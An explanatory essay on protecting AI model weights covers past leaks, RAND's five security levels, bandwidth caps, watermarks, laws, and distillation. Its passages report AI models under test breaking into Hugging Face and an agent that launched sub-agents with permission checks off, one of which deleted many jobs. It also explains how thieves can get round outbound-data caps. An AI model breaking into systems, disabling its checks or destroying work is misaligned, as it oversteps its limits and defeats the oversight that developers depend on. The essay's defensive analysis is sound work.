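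Hardware login keys are small devices that prove a user's identity to a website. The proof is tied to the site's real address, so a fake login page can't reuse it. These keys would probably have stopped the theft at Dropbox in October 2022, the same month as the NovelAI breach. BetaNews' *Dropbox confirms serious security breach in which hackers stole code* reports that a phishing attack captured employees' GitHub credentials and the thief copied 130 repositories. Hardware keys would have protected Suno or GitHub much less, because malicious software on an employee's computer could steal tokens issued after a proper login.

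Separating access to code from access to weights is the most valuable of these measures, because it works even when the others fail. The weights are stored under separate accounts that only the servers running the model and a few named people can use. An intruder with a programmer's GitHub login, or everything on that programmer's laptop, would then get the code but not the weights. At NovelAI this would have blocked every route described above, unless the intruders had compromised one of the people with access or those servers.

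Checking release packages would have caught the Claude Code mistake. Before publication, a script can list every file in the package and stop the release if any isn't on an approved list. Ordinary testing won't catch extra files, because the package still runs normally with them. The law firm Venable makes this point in *When Proprietary Code Escapes* (2026).

Logging bulk downloads can limit a theft in progress, since few employees have a reason to copy thousands of repositories in one go. How much it helps with weights depends on their size:

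time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes ÷ connection speed in bits per second

At 100 megabits a second, NovelAI's 4-gigabyte model takes a little over five minutes to copy, so someone who reads an alert an hour later is too late to stop it. A model with a trillion weights at 2 bytes each would take about 44 hours, which gives staff a chance to intervene, although a faster connection would shorten that in proportion. The attacker may also be an AI model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. For both reasons, the system should cut off an unusual download automatically and let someone restore it afterwards.

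### The cost to small teams

A company of NovelAI's size could reasonably object that these measures would slow it down, and some of them would. Researchers who train models need checkpoints every day, expiring credentials interrupt long jobs, and scanners raise false alarms.

Most of the controls on the list, however, take little money or time. TruffleHog is free, a hardware key costs a few tens of dollars, and a script that checks release packages takes an afternoon to write. Storing weights separately takes more effort, but a small team has fewer people and machines to sort through, and someone who works on the website or the payment system rarely needs to open a checkpoint. A team that can manage only one of the slower controls should choose separate storage and let its programmers work with the code much as before.

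## RAND's 2024 report and the rules for protecting weights

Keeping weights separate from code protects them from a thief with a programmer's login, but it does much less against a criminal gang, a disgruntled engineer or an intelligence service. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND (2024), a US research organisation, tried to work out how much protection is needed against each kind of attacker.

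RAND's 2024 report focuses on weights because most of the money spent building a model goes into producing that single set of files. It cites estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. It also says weights are easier to guard than a model's architecture, which an engineer can memorize and take with them.

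The introduction to RAND's report says that at least one leading model, and arguably a second, had already leaked irreversibly. It doesn't name them, but its footnote cites news stories about the LLaMA and Mistral leaks. The passage doesn't mention NovelAI's breach, which is unsurprising because the report is about frontier models, the most capable of their day.

### How RAND built its scale

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. With their help, it listed 38 ways to steal weights, from password guessing to bribery and military takeover. Most of these had already worked against real organisations. RAND included a few others because most of the experts who commented thought they were likely to appear soon, or because several experts had seen them used in secret.

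It then divided attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and asked the experts to rate how feasible each route was for each class, from 1 to 5. The five security levels are based on those scores. If a route scores 1 for the three weakest classes and 3 for OC4, the defence against it first appears at SL4. Eight of the 38 routes fit this pattern, meaning that criminals could not use them but states probably could.

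| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, hardware login keys, tracking of copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access only through copy-resistant software, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
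| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The scores are rough averages of opinion, and most experts commented on only a minority of the routes. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about the higher levels. Some believed the SL3 measures would hold against anyone, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND considered SL5 unachievable in 2024 and offered the lists as a starting point for security teams, not as a certification standard.

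RAND's most urgent advice was for developers to gather all copies of the weights onto a few monitored systems, cut the number of people who can reach them, and harden the software those people use. They should also prepare for disloyal insiders and pay skilled outsiders to attempt a theft. Experts disagreed about how far to cut access. Some insisted on a few dozen people at most, while others called that unnecessary or impractical. They agreed far more about confidential computing, in which the chip keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected area. RAND expected it to be a major improvement, though it wasn't ready for production use in mid-2024.

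### Where the two leaks fall on the scale

RAND did not assign a level to NovelAI or to Meta's release of LLaMA, so any placement is a matter of interpretation.

NovelAI was probably at about SL1. A company at SL2 keeps its weights on servers, tracks the copies and requires a hardware key for sensitive access. Intruders who got into NovelAI's GitHub account obtained the weights, so at least one of these measures was probably missing or failed, and nothing public suggests that the intruders had a state's resources. The SL1 rating is uncertain because nobody has explained the break-in. If an insider helped, the attacker belongs in OC3, and a company with sound SL2 protection could have lost its weights in the same way. Even a well-protected company will sometimes lose its weights, since each level is meant to stop only most attempts.

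The LLaMA release fell short of SL3, however well Meta guarded its own servers. At SL3, authorised people can work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, which rules out sending download links to thousands of researchers. The leaker had apparently received the files with Meta's approval. RAND lists "organizationally approved access" among its 38 routes, and SL2 does not cover insider threats. The leak also shows a weakness in ranking attackers by resources. This leaker needed only permission, not money or skill, but stopping them would have taken the same level of protection as stopping a crime syndicate.

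### Limiting outgoing data

One of the SL4 measures is a cap, enforced in hardware, on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. At 10 megabits a second, a thief would need:

1 terabyte: 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁷ = 800,000 seconds, or about nine days

4.3 gigabytes: 3.44 × 10¹⁰ ÷ 10⁷ = 3,440 seconds, or about an hour

The larger figure is a plausible size for a frontier model and the smaller one is the size of NovelAI's model, so a developer of large models would get far more warning under the same cap.

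The cap must also leave enough bandwidth to serve customers. Text needs very little. At about 4 bytes per token, a cap of 10 megabits a second allows roughly 300,000 tokens a second, enough for 6,000 people each receiving 50 tokens a second. Images need much more. If each takes half a megabyte, the same cap allows only two or three a second across all customers. NovelAI's whole model was only about the size of 8,600 such images, so any cap loose enough for a busy image service would have let the weights out quickly.

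RAND's experts argued heatedly about these caps. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly free, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate use. They may have disagreed partly because they had different products in mind.

A cap on outbound traffic only delays a thief, and the delay can be shortened. Compressing 16-bit weights to 4 bits cuts the nine days to a little over two. A patient thief can send the file slowly, mixed in with ordinary traffic. A thief with administrator rights may be able to raise a limit that exists only in software, so it is better to enforce the limit in hardware. A cap does not stop someone who carries the weights out on a drive, or an approved recipient who leaks them, as happened with LLaMA.

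### Tracing a stolen copy

Once the weights are out, a forensic watermark may reveal whose copy leaked. One method adjusts the weights very slightly, so that a secret calculation on them spells out a code. Each bit of the code depends on whether a sum is positive:

bit *i* = 1 if Σⱼ Xᵢⱼwⱼ > 0, and 0 otherwise

Here the *w*ⱼ are the weights and X is a table of numbers that the developer keeps private. If each recipient's copy carries a different code, the developer can tell the copies apart. A thief who doesn't know X will struggle to find the watermark, although heavy fine-tuning or merging can degrade it. Even a perfect watermark can't retrieve leaked weights, as Mistral's leak showed.

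### What became binding

RAND's levels are advice. Their closest legal counterpart is the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives developers a way to show that they comply. Signatories must state which attackers they intend to stop, including at least outsiders without state backing and insiders. The code's appendix comes close to SL3. It calls for a register of every place where the weights are stored, encryption, and a review of access rights at least every six months, and it gives limits on output rate as an example of how to harden access.

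California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely on disclosure instead. A large developer must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders. Neither law sets a minimum level of protection. New York's legislature passed a different bill in June 2025, but later amendments brought its wording close to California's.

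| | EU code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Voluntary, supporting a binding duty in the AI Act | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 |
| Protecting weights | Name the attackers to stop and adopt suitable measures | Publish a framework and follow it | Much the same as California |
| Reporting incidents | Five days for a serious breach, including theft of weights | 15 days for a critical safety incident | 72 hours for a critical safety incident |

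SB 53's definition of an incident matters more than its reporting deadline. The theft of weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A foreign intelligence service could steal a developer's best model, and the developer would have nothing to report under that clause until someone was hurt.

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each breach of its own framework. This gives voluntary promises some legal force, but a company that promises less has less to violate. Anthropic has made one of the more detailed commitments. Its Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger safeguards for stronger models, and the company protects its most capable ones under a standard called ASL-3. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company lists ten controls on weights, including limits on outgoing bandwidth, approval of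 access by two people, and hourly re-authentication for powerful cloud accounts. The public version redacts caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six.

None of these rules would have covered either leaked model. The EU presumes that a model belongs in its strictest category if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the two states start at 10²⁶. A common estimate for language models is six operations per parameter per training token. The largest LLaMA model learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, so it took

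6 × 65 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.5 × 10²³

operations, about 18 times too few for the EU and 180 times too few for California. Stable Diffusion, on which NovelAI built, took less than 2 × 10²³ even if its chips ran at full rated speed throughout.

The United States also briefly treated weights as a controlled export. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to many destinations. The rule applied to models above the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations and exempted published weights. In May, two days before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it was withdrawing the rule. The rule would mostly have affected where companies ran their models, because a licence requirement would not have stopped someone from stealing weights.

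### How far practice falls short

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below RAND's SL3, citing two people familiar with security reviews of the companies. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) gives the fullest summary of the report. *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) also puts the companies at or just below SL3, but *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both below it. Reuters could not verify the story.

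Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a fair objection to the precise rating, because an outsider can read a company's policies and interview former staff but can't check whether copying a checkpoint sets off an alarm. An assessment made this way could be too generous as easily as too harsh.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) excludes two groups from the scope of the company's current protection: sophisticated insiders, and state attackers with chains of previously unknown software flaws. The company added that no frontier developer could stop such attackers. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, so by Anthropic's description its protection may fall slightly short of SL3. The size of the gap depends on what "sophisticated" means, because the protection could still cover an ordinary disgruntled employee.

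One incident in the same document, which ai.rud.is describes, suggests how hard insider monitoring is in practice. An Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster holding very sensitive resources. The company did not log this employee's AI use. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. It believes the deletion was a mistake but has no record to confirm this. There is no sign that weights were involved, but SL3 requires human and automated monitoring of any person or system that works with them.

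Anthropic also expects protecting weights to become harder. It is adding computing capacity from suppliers whose security varies, and it thinks AI will strengthen attackers faster than defenders can respond. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies could do much more and that governments should require them to.

### Distillation and stolen research

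Protecting weights would be less worthwhile if rivals could get the same abilities without access to them, most obviously through distillation. US agencies warned about distillation in September 2026, and Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) has a section on illicit distillation of its Claude models. Anthropic named Moonshot and DeepSeek among the Chinese laboratories it accuses of copying those models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

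A bandwidth cap does not help against distillation, in which an attacker trains a model on another model's output. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and a model trained on them gets better at risky tasks such as hacking. At 50 kilobytes each, 10,000 transcripts would pass through a 10-megabit connection in under seven minutes, and they consist of the output that the company sells. Anthropic has a small model paraphrase some of the text that Claude produces between its actions, so that a copier gets less of the original reasoning. The company tested its defences by training models on transcripts, and found that the defences clearly reduced the gains in coding and hacking but had mixed results in biology. It describes them as "not yet highly robust".

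This is a serious objection to guarding only the weights, which RAND never proposed. Distillation is one of the 38 routes it lists, and SL3 limits how many queries a customer can make with one set of credentials. Distilling a model also yields less than stealing it. Someone who distils a model must already have a capable one to train, as Stanford did with LLaMA when it made Alpaca, and gets only the abilities that show up in the transcripts.

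The developer can also cut off a copier's access. In April 2026 contractors at data-labelling firms obtained a key that had given access to several Anthropic models for about two weeks. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning of it. If the contractors had taken the weights, Anthropic could not have stopped them from using the models. Defences against distillation strengthen the case for protecting weights, as Anthropic acknowledges, because theft looks more attractive when easier routes are closed.

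*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train. These techniques are harder to protect than weights. A company can keep weights on a few servers, but techniques also appear in documents and chat messages, and researchers remember them and can reveal them in conversation. The paper identifies 44 routes by which insights can leak, and its main remedy is to let fewer people know the whole of any secret.

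Someone who steals a training technique must still pay for a training run, but stolen weights can be used at once. This advantage shrinks over time. "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that the computing needed for a language model to reach a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, and at constant computing prices, a rival with the latest techniques could match the results of a $200 million training run for about $25 million two years later. Protecting weights therefore mainly delays rivals, and theft does the most damage while a model is new.

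Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat suitable weight security as a precondition for protecting research insights, partly because someone who has the weights can work out some of the techniques used to produce them.
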